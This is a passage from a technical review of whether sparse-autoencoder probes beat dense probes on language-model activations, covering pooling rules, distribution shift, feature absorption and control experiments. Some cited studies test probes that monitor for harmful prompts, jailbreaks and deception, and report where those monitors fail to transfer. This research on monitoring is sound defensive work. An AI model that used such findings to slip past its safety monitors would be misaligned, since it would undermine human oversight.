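The last token can serve as a summary because the model has updated it using all the tokens before it, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains. But the model may not have carried the relevant fact forward to that token. The mean treats all tokens equally, which dilutes a brief signal. For example, a latent that is 8 on one of 400 tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.02 and a maximum of 8. The maximum keeps brief signals but is more sensitive to outliers.

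Attention pooling learns from the labels how much weight to give each token. The vector $v$ gives each token a score, and $q$ determines that score's weight. If $q$ is zero, the result is the plain mean of the scores. If $q$ is a very large multiple of $v$, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, and the result approaches $\max_t (v \cdot x_t)$. A trained attention probe can fall anywhere between these two or weight tokens by something other than their scores.

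Whether a linear probe pools or scores first matters a lot for the maximum but not for the mean, since $\theta \cdot \frac1n\sum_t x_t = \frac1n\sum_t \theta\cdot x_t$. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token before taking the mean, which lets it show which tokens raised the score.

### Why the maximum suits latents better than raw dimensions

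In an invented model with two-dimensional activations, a token expresses a concept when both coordinates of its activation are high. The positive text has three tokens with activations (3, 3), (0, 0) and (0, 0). The negative text has three with activations (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). An SAE has learned the latent $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 4)$.

| Pooled quantity | Positive text | Negative text |
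|---|---|---|
| Last activation vector | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean activation vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Maximum of each dimension | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Maximum of the latent | 2 | 0 |
| Attention-pooled score, $q = v = (1, 1)$ | 5.97 | 2.93 |

Taking the maximum of each dimension combines a 3 from one token with a 3 from another, as if they had occurred together. The latent avoids this because the encoder combines the dimensions within each token before pooling. A dense probe can do the same if it scores each token before pooling. The highest value of $x_1 + x_2$ is then 6 in the positive text and 3 in the negative one. The separation here comes from pooling along a meaningful direction, which doesn't require an SAE.

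Taking the maximum over tokens causes two further problems for raw dimensions. A concept may lower a dimension, in which case the maximum misses the concept. Raw dimensions also vary on every token, so their maxima rise with text length. For example, the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.2, and the largest of 500 averages about 3.0. A latent that is zero on most tokens is less affected, although a long text also gives it more chances to activate spuriously.

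Even so, taking the maximum of each raw dimension can work. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* tested the pooling rules on company reporting about environmental, social and governance matters. The maximum did best on the social and governance tasks, though the last token did best on the environmental one. The maximum may work because, among thousands of dimensions, some are likely to align partly with the concept.

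Pooling scores over tokens can also reduce performance when the probe was trained only on the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted dense directions on the last token and then took their highest score over all tokens. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six cases, lowering AUC by up to 0.10 on truthfulness. The paper attributes the loss to applying a last-token direction to all the other tokens, but it didn't test directions trained on every token.

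Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, build the maximum into the dense probe. Their MultiMax probe passes each activation vector through a small neural network, giving $y_t$, and computes

$$\sum_{h} \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

for several learned directions $v_h$. They designed it for long inputs, where attention pooling can dilute a signal. In the invented example, adding blank tokens until the positive text has 10,000 reduces its attention-pooled score from 5.97 to 0.23, while its highest token score is still 6.

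### Anthropic's early result

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE latents could be competitive with raw activations for classifying prompts. They described the results as preliminary. The classifiers had to distinguish harmful prompts related to biological weapons from harmless ones. They were trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one that the researchers called "human".

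They fitted a logistic regression on the latents with an L1 penalty, which selected latents without a separate top-$k$ step. The baseline was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on raw activations from the middle layer. For both, they tried using activations from the last token and taking the maximum over the prompt, and chose the penalty strength using validation data.

With maximum pooling, the latents did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, or slightly better. Bricken and colleagues say the pooling enabled the latents to outperform raw activations on every synthetic set. On the human set, using only the last token worked better than maximum pooling, and in a test on the larger of their two models, raw activations slightly outperformed the latents. Bricken and colleagues suggest that maximum pooling may overfit to synthetic prompts, because it gives the classifier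 about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token alone.

The largest advantage they quantify is an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90, on prompts translated into other languages or converted into encodings such as base64. The SAE in that test was trained on a mix of 90% biology data, so it was not general-purpose. They also call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when performance matters most.

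In a side experiment, they trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. They suggest that the SAE's L1 penalty shrinks its latents and leaves traces of each one in the residual. Whatever the reason, this result makes a high score on the task weak evidence for the SAE's dictionary.

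Kantamneni and colleagues criticize Bricken and colleagues' pooled baseline for taking the maximum of each raw dimension, since single dimensions are unlikely to have a special meaning. They add that this pooling works poorly, but the scores they list don't include a dense probe that uses it. In Bricken and colleagues' tests, it did better than last-token activations on the synthetic sets. The baseline was therefore usable, but probably not the best available. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

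Their decision trees did better on latents than on raw activations, but a decision tree tests one input at a time, which again puts raw dimensions at a disadvantage. Logistic regression outperformed the trees.

### Using every latent

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) skipped the selection step and fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the full set of latents. They first summed each latent's activations over all the tokens of a text, then binarized the sum, setting it to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise. The result is like a bag-of-words classifier, which records the words a text contains and ignores their order, but with latents in place of words.

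They used three Gemma 2 models and tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Their baselines were a bag-of-words classifier and a dense probe on the last token. They report that the binarized latents beat both on most tasks. For toxicity in five languages, they report F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the latents and 0.80 to 0.85 for the dense probe across different amounts of training data.

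Their scores by layer show a much smaller difference. These are F1 scores for toxicity detection on the texts in their original languages:

| Model and layer | Binarized latents | Dense probe, last token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 9 | 0.759 | 0.772 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 0.794 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Instruction-tuned 9B, layer 9 | 0.754 | 0.755 |
| Instruction-tuned 9B, layer 20 | 0.784 | 0.770 |
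| Instruction-tuned 9B, layer 31 | 0.751 | 0.755 |

Both columns average 0.768. The largest lead for the latents is 0.014, about the size of their largest deficit.

The classifier receives every latent, so any advantage it has can't come from using labels to choose among them. The advantage could come from the dictionary, but it could also come from pooling over all the tokens, from the extra threshold, or from the larger number of inputs, which is 16,384 or about 131,000 instead of the 3,584 in a 9B activation vector. A dense probe pooled over the same tokens would have tested whether pooling explains the advantage. Beating the bag-of-words classifier is some evidence for the latents, since that baseline also uses the whole text, but part of that gain comes from the language model.

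Gallifant and colleagues also tried selecting the 10, 20 or 50 latents with the largest mean difference. They conclude from tests with different amounts of training data that using every latent is better. In another comparison, they report that the small selections had a higher average score and varied less, while the full set had higher maximum scores. Wider SAEs did worse when the classifier used every latent, especially without binarization, possibly because the extra latents gave it more ways to overfit.

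### A dense probe that can use every token

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether pooling could explain the earlier gains. They drew 60 of their datasets at random and trained SAE probes on 128 latents, using the last token, the mean or the maximum. For the dense side, they added an attention-pooled probe. They then counted how often an SAE probe won:

- With the last token for both, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time.
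- With the maximum for the SAE probe and the last token for the dense probe, they won 19.6% of the time.
- With a choice between the last token and pooling on both sides, including attention pooling for the dense probe, they won 8.7% of the time.

In the last comparison, validation AUC decided which version each side used. Kantamneni and colleagues list scores for 46 datasets, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The fall from 19.6% to 8.7% would then rest on only five datasets, so the individual scores are more informative. These are test AUCs, with latents from the SAE whose L0 is 408:

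| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, maximum | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |
| Tweet is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |
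| One sentence neither implies nor contradicts the other | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

Pooling raised the average score of both kinds of probe by about 0.005. The SAE probe trailed the dense probe by 0.015 when both used the last token, and by 0.016 when each used the form of pooling that suited it. Comparing the pooled SAE probe with the last-token dense probe narrows the gap to 0.010 and produces most of the SAE probe's wins.

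Taking the maximum helps when a word or phrase anywhere in the text can determine the label, as with hate speech, but it hurts when the label depends on how two sentences relate, probably because it discards information about which latents were active together and in what order. Taking the mean was much worse than either alternative for SAE probes, with an average AUC of 0.876.

The third comparison both added attention pooling and used validation AUC to choose between versions. The scores suggest that attention pooling matters by itself. The SAE probe with maximum pooling beat the last-token dense probe, by any margin, on 11 of the 46 datasets. On those 11, the SAE probe averaged 0.863 and the last-token probe 0.834. The attention-pooled dense probe averaged 0.869, slightly above the SAE probe, even though these datasets were selected because the SAE probe had beaten the last-token probe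 on them.

Maximum pooling also nearly eliminated the drop in AUC from using a sparser SAE. Lowering L0 from 408 to 68 reduced AUC by 0.002 on average, compared with 0.011 for the last token. In a sparser SAE, a latent that is inactive on the last token may still be active elsewhere in the text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried binarization, with the same threshold of 1, and SAE probes did worse with it than without it. However, they binarized the maximum of each of 128 selected latents, while Gallifant and colleagues binarized the sum of every latent. Discarding the strength of each latent may hurt performance more when the classifier has only 128 latents to combine.

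### What a fair comparison has to match

It is tempting to conclude that pooling explains why the studies disagree. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against this, because Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling. The table shows some of the other differences, including those from Bricken and colleagues:

| Study | Pooling of latents | Latents in the classifier | Dense baseline |
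|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | last token or maximum | all, with an L1 penalty | last token or maximum of each dimension |
| Gallifant and colleagues | sum, then 0 or 1 | mainly all, with an L2 penalty | last token |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | last token, mean or maximum | 128, by mean difference | last token or attention |

The experiment on 46 datasets shows that, within one study, a better-pooled baseline removes much of the apparent gain. Measuring how much pooling contributes to the disagreement between studies would require varying only the pooling. The effect may also depend on the task, since Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that pooling mattered little for theirs.

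Identical pooling options can still put the raw-activation baseline at a disadvantage. Tyagi and Heimersheim apply the same four pooling rules to latents and raw activations, but one of these rules, the maximum, suits latents better than raw dimensions. To compensate, they add an attention probe on the raw activations. This probe had a lower AUC than other probes when there were few positive examples and many negatives. Attention pooling has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, so the simpler dense probes should stay in the comparison when labels are scarce.

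A claimed gain for SAE probes is credible only if the dense probe had a suitable equivalent of every option the SAE probe had. If the SAE probe uses each latent's maximum activation over a text, the dense probe should be able to learn a direction and take the highest score across the text's tokens, or use attention pooling. If the SAE probe uses a threshold, the dense baselines should include a nonlinear classifier. Both sides also need the same labels, the same tokens and an equally thorough search over settings.

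## Testing selected latents on a new distribution

Most of the comparisons so far tested probes on the same kind of text they were trained on. In practice, a probe often has to work on other kinds of text too, and researchers hoped SAE probes would do better there.

Smith and colleagues distinguish three things that a probe can learn from training data. Noise is a pattern that exists only in the training examples. A spurious correlation also holds in other examples from the same source, but not in examples from elsewhere. True signal holds in examples from the same source and from elsewhere. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so it can show that a probe has learned noise but not that it has learned a spurious correlation.

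A dense probe can rely on many weak cues that happen to correlate with the label in the training data. A probe on a few latents can use far fewer of these cues, and if its latents represent the concepts that matter, it should keep working when the cues disappear. But researchers use labels to choose the latents, so a latent that tracks the label in the training data can rank highly, whatever the reason for the correlation.

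In an invented example, a "cue" latent is active on 95% of positives and 5% of negatives in the training data, and a "concept" latent is active on 80% and 2%. Both have the same value whenever they are active, and they are independent within each class. In the new data, the cue latent is active on half of each class, while the concept latent is active at the same rates as before.

| Probe | AUC on the original kind of data | AUC on the new data |
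|---|---|---|
| Cue latent alone | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Concept latent alone | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both, with equal weight | 0.99 | 0.79 |

A probe on the concept latent alone does best on the new data, as hoped. But the training labels don't show which of the two latents tracks the concept. With $k = 1$, the selection step picks the cue latent, and the probe falls to chance. A probe that spreads its weight over both, as a dense probe might in effect do, loses less accuracy.

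### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct test of this hope. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful even if the model would have complied with it. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text intended to get a model past its safeguards) to some of the harmful prompts. They also placed some harmful-looking text inside instructions that made the request harmless.

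They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from the training data. When jailbreaks differed in strength, they put the weaker ones in the training set.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit even the training data. With five or more latents, SAE probes nearly matched the dense probe on the original distribution. They fell further behind out of distribution, although the team had predicted the opposite for good SAEs.

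The team's SAEs were trained on ordinary documents, and the team suspected that this text included too little chat. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Retraining them from scratch on chat data gave similar results, and adding the probes' own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. A shortage of relevant text therefore seems unlikely to be the whole problem, although the team says its measurements may have been too noisy to show smaller effects.

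To measure the SAE's effect separately from that of the selection step, the team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of each activation vector $x$ instead of on $x$ itself. The table shows how much this reduced performance.

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

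This test did not use labels to select latents, and the probe had access to all the information the SAE kept. The loss of 0.04 to 0.05 must therefore come from the SAE itself. Nearly all of this loss would have gone undetected in a test on in-distribution data.

The study had little chance of showing an advantage for SAE probes because the dense probe already scored 0.999. The team had also noticed several accidental cues in the training data through SAE latents, and removing them presumably helped the dense probe as well.

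Dense probes don't always transfer this well. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that linear probes for deception fail even in straightforward scenarios, where they pick up spurious correlations and flag honest responses. A single improved probe raised AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have raised it by 0.108.

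### What could have gone wrong

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have latents for those concepts. Their four explanations for the result have different implications for the dictionary and the selection step.

| Possible explanation | The dictionary | The selection step |
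|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent isn't a simple function of a few concepts | May be perfect | No small set of latents would be enough |
| The SAE hasn't learned the relevant concepts cleanly | Flawed | Can choose only among imprecise latents |
| Some of the relevant directions are missing | Incomplete | Has to use substitutes |
| Accidental cues have latents as good as those for the true signal | May be perfect | Has no reason to prefer the true signal |

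The team guesses that several of these are true at once. The reconstruction experiment supports imprecise or missing directions as an explanation. Its probe wasn't limited to a few latents, so neither the complexity of harmful intent nor a poor choice of latents readily explains that probe's loss. Both could still have contributed to the losses of the probes on selected latents.

Harmful intent may also be a vague category that depends on the labelers' values. If so, the team points out, it is surprising that the dense probe transferred so well between datasets.

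If accidental cues are the main problem, removing the latents that represent them could make SAE probes useful. Smith and colleagues had in effect already removed the cues by cleaning the data, which may be why they found no such benefit. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea on individual latents.

### The living-room latent

Kantamneni and colleagues built out-of-distribution tests for eight of their 113 tasks, with 300 examples each. For three tasks, they changed the language of the texts. For another three, about historical figures, they either changed how the names were written or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. The remaining two, on grammar and entailment, used existing test sets designed to be more extreme than the originals.

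The team compared logistic regression on raw activations with one SAE probe. They didn't use the quiver test, because validation data from the original distribution can't show which probe will do better on the new one. The SAE probe often transferred worse than logistic regression. The team had chosen an SAE with an L0 of 114 because descriptions of its latents were available, although an L0 of 408 worked best on the original distribution.

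One task is to detect whether an English text contains the phrase "living room". Latent 122774 alone does this almost perfectly, and its description mentions living rooms and parlors. The latent's AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. A further test used the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one.

The table shows five of the eight latents with the largest mean differences on the English training texts.

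| What the description mentions | AUC in English | AUC in French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Parts of a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Computer systems, engineering and scientific analysis | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for computer systems looks like an accidental cue. It has no obvious connection with living rooms, and although its AUC is the second-highest of the eight in English, it is slightly worse than chance in French. The living-room latent, by contrast, is correctly described and relevant to the task, but it detects the concept in too narrow a range of texts.

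English labels can't show whether a latent responds only to English text. A latent for "living room" in English and a latent for living rooms in any language would both score close to 1.00 on the training texts, and the one with larger values would rank higher. The result therefore shows that the selected latent was too narrow, but the dictionary may still contain a better one.

This problem isn't limited to one phrase. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied latents in Gemma 3 27B whose descriptions refer to the content of a text. To qualify, a latent had to be active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, which the English living-room latent would probably have failed to do. Karne then measured how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence. These are the results for the deepest of the four layers tested:

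| Version of the sentence | Share of cases missed |
|---|---|
| Reworded English | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian in the Latin alphabet | 25.6% |
| Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet | 34.6% |

The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so the difference between them can't come from the meaning. Karne points out that choosing latents by their response to English and Russian exaggerates the gap between those languages and Serbian but doesn't favor either alphabet. The miss rates follow the order of how common each form probably is in training data. A reader couldn't predict any of this from the latents' descriptions, since a description such as "political leaders" doesn't mention a language.

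The same study found evidence of latents that work across languages. On average, an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their combined active latents, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. A dictionary can therefore contain latents that work across some languages, even if labeled examples in one language aren't enough to identify them.

### Removing latents by their descriptions

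Marks doubts that sparse probes should generalize better merely because they are sparse, and thinks a fairer test would let people keep or remove latents according to what they mean. In earlier work on biographies, Marks and coauthors removed gender-related latents from a classifier so that it would stop relying on gender. This needed no labeled examples that separated gender from the property of interest. Deleting gendered words from the text, a much simpler method, later turned out to do well on the same task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected, but still thinks selecting latents by meaning could work where no such shortcut exists.

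Kantamneni and colleagues automated this kind of pruning for three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly:

1. They took the eight latents with the largest mean differences.
2. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a description of each latent.
3. Another, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The team told it how the test data would differ and asked it to rank accidental cues lower.
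4. They trained probes on the top one, two, and so on up to all eight latents in this ranking, and tested them on the shifted data.

Cutting the probe from eight latents to one raised AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task. On the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, AUC changed by 0.077. The main text calls this an increase, but the appendix and the figure caption describe pruning as a failure on this task, so it must have been a drop. The paper concludes that this task needs all eight latents.

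The gains from pruning are small compared with the drop in performance on the new distribution. In French, the living-room latent alone scores an AUC of 0.64, a gain of 0.024, so the probe on all eight latents must have scored about 0.62. That probe scored nearly 1.00 in English, so pruning recovered roughly 6% of the drop. With 300 balanced examples, an AUC of 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03. Testing both probes on the same examples reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but the gain could still be due to chance.

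The ranking by description wasn't entirely reliable either. It put the laboratory latent last, although that latent had the highest AUC of the eight in French. The team suggests that the description may have been poor, or that the French test set has an accidental cue of its own. The laboratory latent led the living-room latent by only 0.008, so sampling error could also explain its first place.

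Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the latents themselves don't generalize and that accidental cues are not the main reason for the failures. This is convincing for the living-room latent but goes too far as a claim about the whole dictionary, because pruning can only remove latents from the top eight already selected using the labels. It can't add a better latent from outside that group.

### Whether the search missed better latents

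In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched SAEs with about 131,000 latents for the individual latents that best predicted answerability, or whether a question can be answered from the information available. They selected these latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them, and then tested them on four other datasets.

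On SQuAD itself, the best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8, and dense probes had about 0.9. Both varied greatly in accuracy on the other datasets. At the later of the two layers tested, several latents and the dense probe did well on equations with or without an unknown variable. A few latents matched the dense probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD. Some also did fairly well on questions about real or invented celebrities, where the dense probe did badly. The latents did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

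At the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good latents for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. They conclude that the standard search can fail even when good latents are available. Using more latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but didn't improve on the best single latent on the other datasets.

This suggests that the selection step is more of a problem, but the dictionary may also be at fault. Finding a good latent for each dataset is easier than finding one latent for answerability in general. A latent for famous names could solve the celebrity task without representing answerability. If the dictionary divides answerability into such special cases, a search on SQuAD alone could not find them all.

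The choice of labeled data also mattered. When the team searched for latents using the yes-or-no questions instead, results on other datasets were considerably worse. The unanswerable examples in the yes-or-no dataset pair a question with the passage from a similar example, so they cover only one way a question can be unanswerable.

### Feature absorption

The way an SAE is trained can also leave gaps in a latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a fault called feature absorption, which arises when a feature always occurs with a more general one, as "the word is *short*" does with "the word starts with S".

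Suppose these two features have perpendicular directions $s$ (starts with S) and $t$ (the word *short*), each of length 1. The activation vector on "short" is then $s + t$. An SAE with one latent for each feature would represent it with two active latents, both with the value 1. But it could instead give the "short" latent the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt2$ and the value $\sqrt2$, and leave the "starts with S" latent at zero:

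$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t \;=\; \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{s+t}{\sqrt2}.$$

The reconstruction is equally good, but the sum of the latent values falls from 2 to about 1.41 and the number of active latents falls from 2 to 1, so sparsity training favors the second solution. The "short" latent has absorbed part of the more general feature, and the "starts with S" latent no longer activates on "short".

Chanin and colleagues produced this in a small simulation. A general feature was present in 25% of examples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the examples that had the general feature.

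Absorption also occurs in real SAEs. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't respond to "short". A latent that responds to variants of "short" is active instead. Removing that second latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared if that latent's "starts with S" component was taken out first. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones.

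A selected latent will detect a smaller share of the positives in a new distribution if absorbed cases are more common there. Suppose a latent detects a concept perfectly except in absorbed cases, which make up 5% of the positives in the training data and 40% in the new data. The share of positives it detects falls from 95% to 60%, although the latent hasn't changed. Adding the absorbing latents to the probe would help, but ranking latents on labeled examples will find them only if the training data contains enough absorbed cases.

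No one has measured how much absorption contributed to the failures on harmful requests or French texts. Pure absorption can't account for the loss in the reconstruction experiment, because it leaves the reconstruction intact.

Simulations can be used to measure the total loss in performance from a faulty dictionary. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activations from known features and withheld certain combinations of features from training. The label depended on one feature, but a classifier could learn to use another that often occurred with it. They used the withheld combinations as the out-of-distribution test.

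A method that solves for the best sparse code separately for each activation vector reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on this test when given the true dictionary. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the same solver but keeping its dictionary didn't close the gap, so the dictionary's learned directions were wrong. With 500 features or fewer, an older dictionary-learning method found better directions, and its codes reached an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the dense probe.

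The classifier in these experiments received the whole code, without a top-$k$ selection, so a poor choice of latents can't explain the results. They support the original hope that a dictionary helps with new combinations of familiar features, provided the dictionary is good enough. They also show that a dense probe can fail on such combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues didn't test new combinations on real language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts from natural text.

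### Finding personal data in real messages

The main evidence in favor of SAE probes comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese technology company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train the detector only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

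They trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using English and Japanese text. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then used each token's latents to predict which kind of personal data, if any, the token belonged to. The description of the system mentions no separate step for choosing $k$ latents, although training the trees uses labels to select which latents they test.

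The team had several baselines:

- XGBoost and a random forest on raw activations
- an attention probe on raw activations and another on SAE latents
- DeBERTa, a smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task

The team mainly measured recall, because they considered it most important not to miss any personal data. The SAE probe kept its recall much better than the probes on raw activations when the team moved from synthetic to real messages. It also did better than both attention probes, even after the team searched extensively over their settings. The fine-tuned DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a prediction had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough.

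The SAE probe had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting larger models that performed about as well. Both comparisons favor probing over prompting, but they don't show whether SAE latents work better than raw activations. Goodfire notes that a dense probe would bring the same savings.

It isn't clear how much of the advantage in recall comes from the dictionary. XGBoost and random forests test one input at a time, which puts raw dimensions at a disadvantage. Logistic regression and the attention probe don't have this handicap. On raw activations, logistic regression did worse than XGBoost, but the attention probe came closer to the SAE probe. The attention probe also lost to the random forest when both used SAE latents, so the choice of classifier mattered too.

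The team was surprised by its result and suggests several reasons why it differs from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than in other studies. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, so it may have divided concepts less finely. The task was to classify individual tokens rather than whole texts, and much of the text was Japanese. On synthetic data, SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in Japanese and in the mixture of languages, but not in English alone.

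Language may partly explain the contrast with the living-room latent, whose labeled examples were all in English and whose test was in French. Here, the SAE's training text and the labeled examples covered both test languages, so training could favor latents that worked in both.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and used its own platform for this project, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. It still reported that the fine-tuned model was as good or better, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use. But because the real messages are private, others can't easily try a stronger dense probe on them.

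Image models provide some favorable evidence too. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers on SAE latents were more accurate out of distribution than classifiers on the original activations for every model except a ResNet. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before the classifiers were, and the paper speculates that this made the classes easier to learn. If so, some of the gain came from training the SAEs on the task's own images, an advantage that a general-purpose SAE for a language model doesn't have.

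## Controls that separate the dictionary from the selection step

Goodfire's detector for personal data did better on SAE latents than on raw activations, but its baselines didn't include an SAE with random directions. If a random forest had worked as well on the latents of such an SAE, the learned dictionary could not explain the gain. The same doubt applies to any SAE probe that uses labels to pick from thousands of latents.

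To separate the dictionary's effect on probe performance from the selection rule's, researchers can replace either one while keeping the other fixed.

### A two-way design

To replace the dictionary, researchers apply the usual labeled selection to a different set of candidates. Each replacement answers a different question:

| Candidates | What a comparison with the trained SAE shows |
|---|---|
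| Raw activation channels | Whether latents work better than arbitrary axes, though there are far fewer channels to choose from |
| Principal components | Whether latents work better than the directions along which activations vary most |
| Random dictionary with the same width and L0 | Whether training the directions helps, beyond having many sparse candidates |
| Perfect dictionary | How much the SAE loses by learning the true features imperfectly |

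Controls for the selection step keep the trained SAE but choose its latents differently. Comparing the selected latents with random ones shows how much choosing by labels helps. Choosing latents by their descriptions shows how well a person or language model could do without labeled examples. Giving the classifier every latent removes the top-$k$ step, although labels still determine its weights.

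Write $S(D, R)$ for the held-out score of a probe that uses dictionary $D$ and selection rule $R$. The dictionary effect under a given rule is

$$S(\text{trained}, R) - S(\text{random}, R),$$

and the selection effect for a given dictionary is

$$S(D, \text{top } k \text{ by labels}) - S(D, \text{random } k).$$

The texts, pooling, $k$, classifier and tuning have to be the same throughout. Here is an example with invented AUCs:

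| | 16 latents chosen with labels | 16 random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Random dictionary | 0.81 | 0.60 |

With labeled selection, the dictionary effect is 0.09. With random latents it is −0.04, so training the SAE made a random handful of its latents less useful for probing. This could easily happen in practice because training produces specialized latents. A latent that responds to legal citations is inactive on nearly every email, whereas a random direction responds a little to everything.

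The selection effect is 0.34 for the trained SAE and 0.21 for the random dictionary. Someone who compared only the two scores in the top row might credit the SAE with the whole 0.34, nearly four times its contribution under labeled selection. The 0.13 difference between the two selection effects is an interaction that can't be assigned to the dictionary or the selection alone, because specialized latents gain more from being selected.

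The relevant dictionary effect is 0.09 for someone who intends to select latents with labels anyway. They can't decide from this effect alone whether to use an SAE probe. If a dense probe scored 0.93 on the same texts, it would be the better classifier, even though the dictionary helped the SAE probe.

### Why selection works on random directions

It may seem surprising that a random dictionary could score 0.81, since random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular to any given target. *SynthSAEBench* gives the exact distribution. In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between two random directions follows a Beta$(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2})$ distribution. If $F_d$ is its cumulative form, the probability that none of $N$ random directions has an absolute cosine above $c$ with the target is

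$$F_d(c^2)^N.$$

For 131,072 directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, the best typically has a cosine of about 0.08, so it captures only 0.6% of the target's squared length. (The paper's shortcut, $\sqrt{\ln N / d}$, gives 0.057, which is too low. Adding a factor of 2 inside the root brings it close to the exact value.)

If activations varied equally in every direction and an ideal linear probe had an AUC of 0.99, the best random direction would reach only about 0.57. But real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can greatly change this result.

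Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activation vectors of the two classes, and $V$ the total variance within the classes, summed over all dimensions. Along a random direction, the gap between the class averages is typically around $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt d$, and the standard deviation within each class is around $\sqrt{V/d}$. The best of 131,072 directions has a gap about 4.5 times the typical size. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation cancels $d$:

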